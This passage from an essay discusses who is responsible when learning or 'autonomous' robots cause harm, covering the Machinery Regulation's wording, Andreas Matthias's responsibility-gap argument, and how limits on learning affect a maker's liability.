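One reply is that engineers use "autonomous" more narrowly, for a machine that works without constant human control. The Machinery Regulation refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and still places every duty on a person or company. Using the word therefore need not change who is legally responsible, but in ordinary speech it may still change whom people blame, for instance when a company tells an injured guest that the swarm "decided" to take another route. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident to two groups, using the word with only one of them, and comparing whom they blame.

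The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and the maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control its behaviour, whether or not anyone calls the machine autonomous.

The maker controls whether to sell a machine that can learn without limits. If a gripper injures someone while using a pressure inside its tested range, the maker approved that range. If the software pushed the pressure beyond the range, the maker failed to enforce the limit, unless the operator had disabled the valve that limits pressure. Limits on learning therefore close much of the gap in liability, because the maker can foresee the kind of failure even if it can't predict the specific action.

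They cannot close it for a hazard that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as a jam that appears only when a particular crowd meets a particular mixture of old and new robots. If the swarm was defective, the maker may still have to compensate an injured guest under liability without fault, but that does not mean anyone deserves blame.
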